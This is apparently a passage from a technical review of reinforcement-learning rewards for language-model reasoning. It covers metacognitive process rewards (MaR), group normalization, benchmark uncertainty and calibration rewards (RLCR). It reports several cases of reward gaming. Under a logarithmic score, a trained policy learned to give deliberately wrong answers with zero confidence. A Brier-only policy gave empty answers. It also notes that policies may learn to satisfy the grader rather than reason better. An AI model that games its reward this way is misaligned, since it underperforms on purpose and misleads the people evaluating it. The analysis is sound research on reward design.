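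When seven of eight rollouts are right, a correct answer adds only 1 − *f* = 0.125 to a rollout's advantage. On a question with five gold units, a correct rollout that states one unit fewer than average loses 0.2, so its advantage is negative. When only one of eight is right, a wrong rollout has a positive advantage if its process score is more than 0.125 above the average, though the one correct rollout will usually have a larger advantage. MaR therefore often trains the policy away from correct answers with below-average process scores on easy questions, and towards wrong answers with above-average process scores on hard ones.

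One way to prevent this is to reward good reasoning only when the answer is right. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this in the second training stage of *SCOPE-RL*. A wrong rollout gets 0, and a correct one gets a score based on how concise it is and how many of its steps a language model judges useful. They argue that a process reward on wrong rollouts could encourage short or fluent wrong answers, although their main ablations do not include a version with that reward. Applying the same rule to the four rollouts would leave A at 1.45 and B at 2.7 and reduce C and D to 0. The advantages would be +0.37, +1.47, −0.92 and −0.92, so training would again favour both correct rollouts, and B more than A, but would no longer distinguish C from D.

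Experiments with a different pair of rewards support this rule. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The models quickly learned to be brief, the easier of the two goals, and at first became less accurate. Halving the weight of the length reward made little difference. When models could earn the length reward only for correct answers, the AIME accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of its responses over the limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2%.

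The length reward competes with accuracy more directly than the knowledge reward does, since a policy that recalls relevant facts is often more likely to answer correctly. Still, listing facts and following its own plan are probably easier for the policy to learn than solving the problem. Chen and colleagues don't include training curves for the three rewards, so it's unclear whether the policy improved its lists and plans before its answers or improved them all together.

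Liu, Dong and colleagues also propose normalizing each reward separately within the group before adding them, because normalizing only the sum loses information. With two rollouts and two binary rewards, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the second pair differ on both rewards. Separate normalization fixes this and gave better results in most of their tests, but it would make the reversal in the four-rollout example worse. The correctness reward has the most influence on the sum there because it varies most within the group, with a standard deviation of 0.5 against about 0.3 for each of the others. Normalizing separately removes that extra influence. If the four rollouts made up the whole batch, A's advantage would fall from −0.30 to −0.66 and C's would rise from +0.19 to +0.54.

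### Questions that every rollout gets right or wrong

Outcome-only training provides no learning signal when every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong, but MaR still ranks the rollouts. If the four rollouts kept their knowledge and regulation scores but all had wrong answers, their totals would be 0.45, 1.7, 1.8 and 0.7, and their advantages would be −1.20, +0.90, +1.07 and −0.78. If all four were right, every total would be 1 higher and the advantages would be the same.

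*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) derives the general result for a reward that combines accuracy with answer diversity. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance. When accuracy is the same for the whole group, its variance and the covariance are both zero, so only the variance of the other reward remains. For MaR, this is the variance of the knowledge and regulation rewards taken together.

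This could matter a lot, because uniform groups are common. In *DAPO*, the number of questions that the policy answered correctly every time kept growing during training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counts how often each question contributed to an update when the policy produced eight rollouts at a time, as in MaR. Easy questions contributed to an average of 5.26 updates per run, compared with 2.14 for questions that the policy was slow to learn. A shortage of updates doesn't fully explain the slow learning, however, because 35 of the 156 slow questions contributed at least as often as the average learnable question.

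The extra ranking may also change what the policy learns from hard questions. When successes are rare, most groups are entirely wrong and DAPO discards them. Each group it keeps contains at least one success, so every wrong rollout in it has a negative advantage. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows mathematically that this filtering strengthens the push away from wrong responses much more than the push towards rare correct ones. In an all-wrong group, MaR gives the policy something to move towards, such as recalling a relevant fact or carrying out a plan. This helps only if the wrong rollouts it ranks highest are closer to a solution.

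The first stage of training in *SCOPE-RL* approaches the same problem more cautiously. Before training, a language model breaks each problem into sub-questions whose answers a program can check. If fewer than half of the eight rollouts solve a problem, the policy tries again, seeing the sub-questions but not their answers. It gets credit for a sub-answer only if that answer and all the earlier ones are right. After this stage alone, Qwen3-8B averaged 65.9% on four mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 55.8% after outcome-only training. A version without the sub-questions scored 56.9%. Liu, Xu and colleagues show that ranking failed attempts can be very useful when the ranking depends on checkable progress. A gold unit is weaker evidence of progress, because a policy can state a fact without using it.

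Uniform groups also make MaR more sensitive to errors by the grader. Suppose all eight rollouts are right and state the same gold units, but the grader gives seven of them 1.0 for following their plans and the eighth 0.75. The eighth rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38, the same values as if the eighth had been the only wrong answer. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference, so a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.25 would have almost exactly the same effect. Such small gaps usually matter little in a mixed group, where the difference between right and wrong answers is much larger, but they may be all that the policy learns from in a uniform group.

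### Results on 22 benchmarks

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B with the DAPO algorithm for 270 steps, using eight rollouts per question and the 397-billion-parameter grader. Each step used 224 questions, so training went through the set of roughly 32,000 almost twice. They evaluated the trained policies on about 16,000 questions from 22 benchmarks: six in science, four in medicine, three on reasoning over long documents, seven in mathematics and two in logic. They compared each policy with the original model and, on ten of the benchmarks, also with a version trained by DAPO on correctness alone.

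For the science and medical tests, each model received only the question, without the instructions to list knowledge and write a plan, so any gain comes from a change in the policy rather than a better prompt. Three of the ten tests, FrontierScience, ResearchQA and LLMEval-Med, use rubrics to score open-ended responses. The averages below are percentages calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Training | Seven benchmarks scored by answer | Three scored by rubric | All ten |
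|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | none | 62.2 | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| | correctness only | 63.4 | 55.2 | 61.0 |
| | MaR | 64.6 | 56.5 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | none | 66.1 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
| | correctness only | 67.3 | 59.6 | 65.0 |
| | MaR | 68.8 | 64.9 | 67.6 |

MaR raised the larger model's average score by 3.0 percentage points over the original model and by 2.6 over outcome-only training. For the smaller model, the gains were 1.7 and 1.2 points. Outcome-only training raised scores on benchmarks graded by answer but lowered them on benchmarks graded by rubric, so its overall gain was only about half a point for either model.

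On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, the larger model went from 67.0% to 71.1% with outcome-only training and 74.7% with MaR. The smaller model went from 63.3% to 65.9% and 68.7%, respectively. Outcome-only training accounted for more than half of the larger model's improvement. Gunjal and colleagues chose the science training questions to match the categories in GPQA-Diamond. Both training methods used questions from this collection, so the match doesn't favour MaR over outcome-only training, but it makes GPQA-Diamond a weak test of whether the gains extend to unfamiliar material.

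The largest difference is on FrontierScience, a set of expert-level scientific tasks, where the larger model scored 42.4% before training, 39.0% after outcome-only training with DAPO and 50.0% after MaR. That 11-point lead over DAPO makes up about two-fifths of MaR's total lead across the ten benchmarks, and without it the average lead would be 1.7 points instead of 2.6. The smaller model's score fell slightly with MaR, from 34.7% to 34.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude from the ten benchmarks that stronger models benefit more from metacognitive rewards. Without FrontierScience, however, the gains over the original models are 1.9 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger, a small difference on which to base a trend across two model sizes.

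MaR also improved mathematics scores, although the training questions came from the science and medical collections. On AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, the smaller model gained 6.0, 6.6 and 10.6 points, and the larger gained 8.7, 8.0 and 8.7. Both improved by less than two points on MATH-500, an easier set of competition problems. Both scored slightly lower on the two logic benchmarks, FOLIO and ProofWriter, which test whether conclusions follow from stated premises. Across all nine mathematics and logic benchmarks, the average rose from 69.7% to 71.9% for the smaller model and from 72.7% to 75.1% for the larger.

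For mathematics and logic, the paper compares MaR only with the original models. In other work, training on correctness alone has raised AIME scores by far more than MaR did, so MaR's AIME gains do not show that the knowledge and regulation rewards were responsible. Training on the same questions with only the outcome reward might have produced some or all of the improvement.

### How far chance could account for the gains

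Chen and colleagues report no error bars and no repeated training runs. It is possible to estimate some of the uncertainty from the size of the benchmarks. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, the standard error of its score on *n* questions is at most about

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 74.7% has a standard error of about 3.1 points. MaR leads DAPO by 3.6 points, or about seven questions. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 4.5 points. It is probably smaller, because both models answered the same questions and would have found many of the same ones easy or hard. For example, if exactly one model was right on 15% of the questions, the standard error would be 2.7 points. Even then, the lead in this result alone could easily be due to chance.

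Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, and a gain of 8.7 points is fewer than three problems. Pooling the three contests gives better evidence, since the larger model gained an average of 8.5 points across 90 problems and the smaller model gained 7.7. Both models improved on all three contests, but these six gains are not independent because the models attempted the same problems.

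Chen and colleagues appear to have averaged several answers to each question. A gain of 6.0 points on 30 problems would be 1.8 problems, which is impossible if each model answered each problem once. No whole number of correct answers out of 198 rounds to 67.0% either. Averaging reduces the random error from sampling answers, but not the error from using so few questions.

MaR beat DAPO on all ten science and medical benchmarks for the larger model and on nine of ten for the smaller, losing by only 0.2 points on the tenth. A lead this consistent is unlikely to be just noise from the choice of test questions, so it is more convincing than any single score.

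But the consistency doesn't rule out a lucky training run. Reinforcement learning depends on random sampling, so two runs with the same settings can produce policies of different quality. A policy from a good run would tend to do better on every benchmark. Other researchers have taken more care over this, such as Liu, Dong and colleagues, who ran their tool-use experiments five times and plotted the spread. MaR's main comparison with DAPO has one pair of runs for each model size. Both pairs favour MaR, as do most of the runs in which Chen and colleagues changed the reward or the grader.

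### Taking away one reward at a time

Chen and colleagues retrained the larger model three times, each time without one of the rewards. The table compares these runs with the original model, the outcome-only run and the full-reward run. The last column combines the science and medical averages, weighted by number of benchmarks (six science, four medical).

| Rewards used to train Qwen3.5-9B | Science | Medical | All ten |
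|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 63.8 | 66.0 | 64.6 |
| correctness | 64.1 | 66.4 | 65.0 |
| knowledge and regulation | 66.5 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| regulation and correctness | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| knowledge and correctness | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.0 |
| all three | 67.6 | 67.7 | 67.6 |

Surprisingly, the policy trained without the correctness reward was more accurate in science than the policy trained on correctness alone. It averaged 66.5%, 2.4 points higher, even though its reward never depended directly on whether the answer was right.

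Some gold units practically reveal the answer, like the one that describes dyshormonogenesis in the thyroid question. The knowledge reward thus carries indirect information about the answers and can act as a correctness reward with partial credit. It may be more reliable than a correctness reward where the reference answer is poor, as in the question about vestigial organs.

The small gain from outcome-only training fits this explanation. In *SCOPE-RL*, outcome-only training raised Qwen3-8B from 40.5% to 55.8% on mathematics questions whose answers a program could easily check. Many of MaR's training questions have whole paragraphs as reference answers, which are harder to match. The two experiments also started from different models, so this comparison can't show that noisy grading caused the small gain. But it suggests that correctness alone was an unusually weak reward in this experiment,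 which would make it easier for MaR to look good.

In science, every version with a knowledge or regulation reward beat the outcome-only run, by 1.5 to 3.5 points. This makes it less likely that MaR's lead came from one lucky run. The results in medicine are weaker, since only the full reward scored clearly higher than outcome-only training. The three versions with one reward missing scored between 66.2% and 66.8%, against 66.4% for outcome-only training.

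Removing each of the three rewards in turn produced differences too small to rank them. Chen and colleagues conclude that supervision of the process is central to MaR because removing the knowledge or regulation reward generally hurt more than removing the correctness reward. But in science, the versions with one reward missing score within a point of each other. Chance on GPQA-Diamond alone could shift the difference between two six-benchmark averages by about half a point, and the other five benchmarks and differences between training runs could shift it further. In medicine, removing the regulation reward lowered the score by only 0.1 points more than removing the correctness reward.

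### Process scores from the training grader

To test whether the policy had become better at metacognition, Chen and colleagues gave the original 9-billion-parameter model and its MaR-trained version questions about long documents, a kind of task absent from training. This time both models received the instructions to list knowledge and write a plan. Qwen3.5-397B scored the results with the same three rewards that it had used in training. The gains are in percentage points:

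| Benchmark | Knowledge | Regulation | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocQA | 22.1 | 19.1 | 7.9 |
| LongMIT | 14.4 | 5.8 | 11.8 |
| LongReward | 15.2 | 7.1 | 9.8 |

The policy clearly learned to earn higher process scores on a new kind of task. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because training had optimized the policy for the same grader's scores for 270 steps. The scores would also rise if the policy had learned to write plans that this grader scores highly, or lists that happen to match more units. Some of the gain may also come from labelling the sections properly, since a missing knowledge list scores 0 and the trained policy had long practice with the layout, while the original model had none.

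The average improvement of 9.8 points in correctness is harder to dismiss, but it is much larger than the 3.0-point gain on the ten science and medical benchmarks. The original model may have scored lower because the instructions were unfamiliar. A comparison without the layout, or with an outcome-only policy trained on it, would help separate this effect from a real improvement.

A different grader would also have made the process scores more convincing. Liu, Xu and colleagues evaluated their policies with language models other than the one used for scoring in training, and asked three experts to compare 200 pairs of solutions with correct answers. The experts preferred the solution from the process-reward method over the one from outcome-only training 70.5% of the time. This shows that a process reward can improve reasoning in ways that people notice, although this one rewarded useful steps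 and brevity, and only when the answer was correct.

Chen and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between the three rewards, which measure how similarly two rewards rank the responses. A value of 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Across the three long-document benchmarks, correctness had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.62 with knowledge and 0.47 to 0.54 with regulation. Knowledge and regulation were less correlated with each other, at 0.32 to 0.38, so these two rewards overlap only partly.

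These correlations suggest that reversals like the one between A and C are exceptions, since responses with good lists and faithful plans usually have better answers. But the correlations mix different questions, while training compares rollouts for the same question. Easy questions tend to produce both complete lists and right answers, while hard ones tend to produce neither. This creates a correlation even if a better list never helps the policy answer a given question. The grader also assigns all its scores in one reading, with access to the reference answer. Its prompt forbids using that answer for the process scores, but a language model may not keep the judgements fully separate.

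### Other explanations for the gain

MaR gave the policy much more outside information than DAPO did. Besides the verdict on its answer, each rollout received a score based on facts written by GPT-5.1 and on a much larger grader model's assessment of how well the rollout followed its plan. The policy never saw GPT-5.1's lists, but training reinforced statements that matched them, so over many rollouts it could pick up some of GPT-5.1's knowledge and its criteria for what is important. This resembles distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The policy could also learn a lot from the grader, which averages 74.4% on the ten benchmarks. MaR closed about 30% of the gap between the original 9-billion-parameter model and the grader.

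Results with a smaller grader give a rough idea of how much the large grader contributed. When Qwen3.5-9B graded the rollouts, the trained policy averaged 65.9% in science and 66.6% in medicine, compared with 67.6% and 67.7% under the 397-billion-parameter grader. Its average over all ten benchmarks was about 66.2%, which is 1.2 points above outcome-only training, compared with 2.6 points under the larger grader. So more than half of MaR's lead disappeared when the grader was no larger than the policy. The remaining lead can't come from a stronger grader, but GPT-5.1's lists were still part of the reward.

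A more detailed score might also explain much of the improvement, whatever it measures. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical conversations with several kinds of reward. When a grader only rated each response from 1 to 10, the policy scored 23.9% on their HealthBench test. It scored 31.7% when the grader could compare the response with a reference answer, and 35.9% when the grader had a rubric written from that answer. None of these rewards involved metacognition. The scores differed because some graders had better information about what a good response contains, which the gold units also provide.

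A rubric reward would therefore have been the most informative baseline, and it would have been convenient to run because Gunjal and colleagues had already written a rubric for every question in the two collections that Chen and colleagues used. Training on those rubrics with the same 397-billion-parameter grader would have shown whether separating knowledge from regulation works better than scoring a checklist. Without that run, the results support the claim that MaR beats a reward for correctness alone, but not that it beats the rubric rewards it is meant to replace.

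This gap matters more for the rubric-scored benchmarks, because a reward for stating relevant facts teaches the policy to include more of the content they score. MaR's lead over DAPO for the larger model was 5.3 points on these three benchmarks and 1.5 points on the other seven. Some of the 5.3 points may reflect more complete responses rather than better reasoning, especially since rewarding coverage made responses much longer in Ryu and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues do not report test response lengths.

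The layout could also have helped. A policy that practises recalling facts before it answers might improve even if only the answer earns a reward. Training with the same instructions and the correctness reward alone would test this. Chen and colleagues don't say whether their DAPO run used those instructions. If it did, that run already rules out the layout as the main cause; otherwise, the comparison changes both the instructions and the reward.

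It is also unclear whether Chen and colleagues discarded uniform groups. They write the DAPO objective without this step and don't mention whether they used it, although it was the most valuable change in the original DAPO experiments, as *Learning from Hard Prompts* also points out. If they kept these groups, many questions would have contributed nothing to the outcome-only run while still contributing to MaR. Part of MaR's lead would then come from having a ranking for more groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a way to build such a ranking from the policy's own uncertainty about each token, with no grader or knowledge lists. A comparison with such a method would show whether metacognitive content matters or whether almost any sensible ranking would help as much.

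No independent group appears to have published a replication of MaR by early October 2026. A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, also uses a model's judgements of itself in training, but its goal is faithful calibration, where the confidence a model states matches the confidence implied by how consistently it answers.

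Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and the quality of the written process, but not calibration, and they report no ECE, Brier score or AUROC. MaR does not require the policy to estimate how likely it is to be right. It also keeps the incentive to guess, because a wrong answer still scores no lower than no answer. The policy could therefore recall more facts, follow its plans more closely and answer more questions correctly while remaining just as confident in its wrong answers.

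## Rewarding calibrated confidence

A reward must depend on a policy's confidence to make that confidence match its accuracy. Damani and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the policy states the probability that its answer is right and loses reward in proportion to the squared error of that probability. On questions like those in training, RLCR removed most of the overconfidence while barely reducing accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the stated confidence was much better than after outcome-only training but still often wrong.

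### Correctness minus the Brier score

An RLCR rollout contains reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25, and at 0 they are both 0.

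The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so its expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. Some other sensible-looking penalties, such as the absolute difference between *q* and *c*, lack this property. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a policy that states 0.7 loses 0.42 on average under the absolute difference, while one that claims certainty loses only 0.30. Under the squared difference, the average losses are 0.21 and 0.30, so stating the true probability is better.

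The full reward keeps this property. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p*(1 − (1 − *q*)²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is a penalty for misstating the probability. It is zero only when *q* = *p*, and the policy then earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² increases with *p*, the best policy gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability. If the policy's evidence about the child with the goitre makes dyshormonogenesis 60% likely and iodine deficiency 30% likely, stating those probabilities earns an average of 0.36 for the first diagnosis and 0.09 for the second. Claiming certainty in dyshormonogenesis would earn an average of only 0.20.

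A particular answer is either right or wrong, so *p* has to describe what the policy can determine with its limited knowledge and computation. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy's stated confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones. A policy that could not tell easy questions from hard ones would do best to state its average accuracy every time, which would give it an AUROC of 0.5.

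The reward for correctness must also be large enough relative to the penalty for miscalibrated confidence. If a correct answer were worth 0.5 instead of 1, an honest policy's expected reward would be *p*² − 0.5*p*, which is negative for any *p* between 0 and 0.5. The policy could get 0 instead by giving an answer certain to be wrong, with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the correctness reward must be at least as large as the greatest possible difference between the penalties for a right and a wrong answer at the same confidence. For the Brier score that difference is 1, so equal weights just meet the requirement.

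### Why the logarithmic score fails

Another well-known proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, has no such limit. Its penalty is −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. If it replaces the Brier score in the reward, an honest policy expects

*p* − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

The entropy *H*(*p*) measures uncertainty. It is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under either rule.

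| Chance of being right | Expected reward with Brier score | Expected reward with logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, a sincere attempt scores higher on average than a deliberately wrong answer only if its chance of success is above about 0.65. A larger reward for correctness would lower this threshold, but never to zero.

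Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a small guessing game. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1 with zero confidence, although −1 was never correct. Under the logarithmic score, the policy learned to give that answer almost every time, so it had perfect calibration and zero accuracy. Under the Brier score, it kept guessing, with an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02.

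The logarithmic score did much less damage on HotpotQA. The policy's accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% under the Brier score, and its ECE was 0.07 instead of 0.03. The game's prompt gave the policy a way to fail on purpose, but on HotpotQA it would have had to discover one. Damani and colleagues suggest that the risk depends on the data and the size of the model.

Removing the correctness reward altogether was far worse. A policy trained on the Brier score alone, with the reward applied to the entire rollout, learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

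### Hard questions and group normalization

An honest policy's expected reward is *p*², so it gains less from the same improvement on hard questions than on easy ones. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under outcome-only training, either improvement would add 0.10.

The extra reward for a right answer on an individual rollout also grows with the policy's confidence. At confidence *q*, a right answer earns 2*q* more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, so a rare success on a problem where the policy has very low confidence receives little reinforcement.

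Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can cancel this effect. If eight rollouts all state the same confidence and three are right, the advantages are 1.29 and −0.77 whatever that confidence is, the same as in outcome-only training. But Damani and colleagues left out the division, so the incentive was still weaker on hard questions in their experiments.

There is a good reason to leave it out, which Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, demonstrate. They studied policies that predict random events, where every rollout in a group faces the same outcome. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, three rollouts predict it with probabilities of 70%, 80% and 90%, and the reward is minus the Brier score:

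| Stated probability | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Expected advantage without division | Expected advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.003 | −0.81 |
| 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | +0.007 | +0.17 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.003 | +0.64 |

The division makes training favour 90% instead of the true probability. When the event happens, the three rewards are close together, so the division magnifies their differences. When it doesn't happen, the rewards are about four times as spread out, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence relative to the reward. The imbalance grows as the policy becomes more confident.

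Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments and a logarithmic reward. ECE was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, while accuracy was nearly the same. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes an event-forecasting system that also omits this division. It adds that the distortion from the division doesn't always produce overconfidence, because it can also flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes. In RLCR, the rollouts in a group can give different answers, some right and some wrong, so the division's effect is harder to predict.

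### Results on HotpotQA and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with 32 rollouts per question, and separately on 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each policy on questions like those in training and on unfamiliar datasets. As another comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier to estimate whether the outcome-only policy's solutions were right.

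| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
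| Mathematics | none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| | correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | correctness only, plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR's accuracy was 0.9 percentage points below that of outcome-only training, well within the margin of error of about 3 points. Those test questions included both paragraphs needed to answer them. On a harder set with paragraphs missing, as they were in training, outcome-only training had an accuracy of 46.0% and an ECE of 0.54. RLCR had an accuracy of 44.4%, an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.80. The model trained with RLCR had learned to lower its confidence when information was missing.

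Most of this improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues prompted the outcome-only policy to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR policy had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis, and its responses averaged 113 tokens instead of 249.

The classifier is a stronger alternative to RLCR. In mathematics its ECE equalled RLCR's, and its AUROC was considerably higher. It also cannot reduce accuracy, because it does not change the policy. But it did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar tasks, and it requires running a second large model for every answer.

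In mathematics, the RLCR policy's analyses were generic and seldom referred to steps in the solution. To improve them, the researchers first trained the model to imitate 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1 and then applied RLCR. This raised AUROC in mathematics to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks dropped to 43.8%. The policy often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put a seemingly random number in the answer field. Telling it in the prompt not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from wrong entries in the answer field.

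### Confidence on unfamiliar tasks

Further experiments measured how outcome-only training affects calibration. Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with Qwen3-8B and with OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) ran similar comparisons on their own selection of test sets, using models that included an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The table gives ECE on unfamiliar tasks.

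| Source | Model | Trained on | Before training | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
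| | Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| | Llama-8B | mathematics | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

On tasks unlike those in training, outcome-only training raised ECE in seven of the eight runs and left it unchanged in the other. The increase ranged from 0.01 to 0.14, so the harm is fairly consistent but often small, and all the models were badly calibrated to begin with. On tasks like those in training, ECE fell in seven of the eight runs, as accuracy rose closer to the models' confidence. Outcome-only training seems to make a model overconfident mainly on tasks where its new skill doesn't apply.

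RLCR had a much lower ECE in every run, but this overstates how well it could judge unfamiliar questions. In the first run, its accuracy on SimpleQA was 12.1%, with an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, its accuracy was 91.3%, with an ECE of 0.30. If it was overconfident throughout SimpleQA and underconfident throughout CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on the first and 61% on the second, a difference of only 15 percentage points when its accuracy differed by 79.

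RLCR's average ECE on the six unfamiliar datasets was 0.21. A policy with the same accuracy on each dataset that stated 56% confidence for every answer would have averaged 0.23. Much of the improvement over 0.46 could therefore come from the policy no longer stating complete confidence. The AUROC of 0.68 is better evidence that its stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

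On CommonsenseQA, outcome-only training had a lower ECE than RLCR (0.09 versus 0.30). Damani and colleagues attribute this to coincidence, because the outcome-only policy stated 85–100% confidence everywhere and happened to be right about 90% of the time on this dataset. That explains the outcome-only result, but RLCR was still underconfident. Training on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs may have made it more cautious in general, even on easy questions.

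After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had higher average accuracy on unfamiliar tasks than outcome-only training, but almost all of this gain came from two mathematics datasets, where it led by 6 to 7 points. After training on mathematics instead, RLCR was 1.6 points less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. A calibration reward therefore doesn't reliably make a policy more accurate on new tasks.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

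*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that a single reward cannot serve both accuracy and calibration well. If a policy is overconfident on average but its more confident rollouts are more often correct, training lowers its average confidence by making those rollouts less likely. This reduces accuracy because many of them are correct.

The proof of this conflict makes a restrictive assumption, that accuracy stays fixed while calibration improves. An overconfident policy can then close the gap between confidence and accuracy only by stating lower confidence, when in practice it could also be right more often. If accuracy may change and the calibration penalty is the squared gap, the conflict disappears, because moving probability towards correct rollouts raises accuracy at least as much as it raises average confidence, so the gap can't widen.

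RLCR's formula suggests a different source of tension, because the Brier penalty is larger for right answers than for wrong ones when confidence is below 0.5. At a confidence of 0.2, for example, the penalty is 0.64 for a right answer and 0.04 for a wrong one. With the correctness reward included, the right answer still earns more, but only by 0.4. Calibrated policies have low confidence on hard problems, so accuracy would be most likely to suffer there.

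The experiments in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* fit that pattern. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR scored 32.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% for outcome-only training. On AIME 2025, RLCR scored 24.1% and outcome-only training scored 28.3%. RLCR scored 1.6 to 3.0 points higher on three easier mathematics benchmarks. Across all five benchmarks, RLCR averaged 56.5% and outcome-only training averaged 57.4%.

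The paper also reports a higher average for outcome-only training, 60.4%, from a run that measured confidence from token probabilities instead of requiring the policy to state it. Part of RLCR's apparent loss may therefore come from requiring the policy to state its confidence. However, RLCR also did worse on programming, dropping from 32.0% to 26.7% on one version of LiveCodeBench and by smaller amounts on two other tests.

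The proposed solution gives the reasoning and the confidence separate rewards. The reasoning and answer tokens receive an advantage based only on correctness. The tokens that state the confidence receive an advantage based on how far the stated number is from a target. This target is a weighted average of the rollout's own correctness and the fraction of its group that was right. With equal weights and three right answers in a group of eight, the target would be 0.69 for a right rollout and 0.19 for a wrong one. The group's fraction is a less noisy measure of the question's difficulty than a single success or failure.

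This policy averaged 60.8% on the five mathematics benchmarks with an ECE of 0.128. Its ECE was only slightly better than RLCR's 0.139, but its AUROC on MATH-500 and the two AIME sets ranged from 0.86 to 0.95, compared with 0.62 to 0.82 for RLCR. When the researchers kept the same targets but removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that separate rewards help, and it doesn't rely on the proof.

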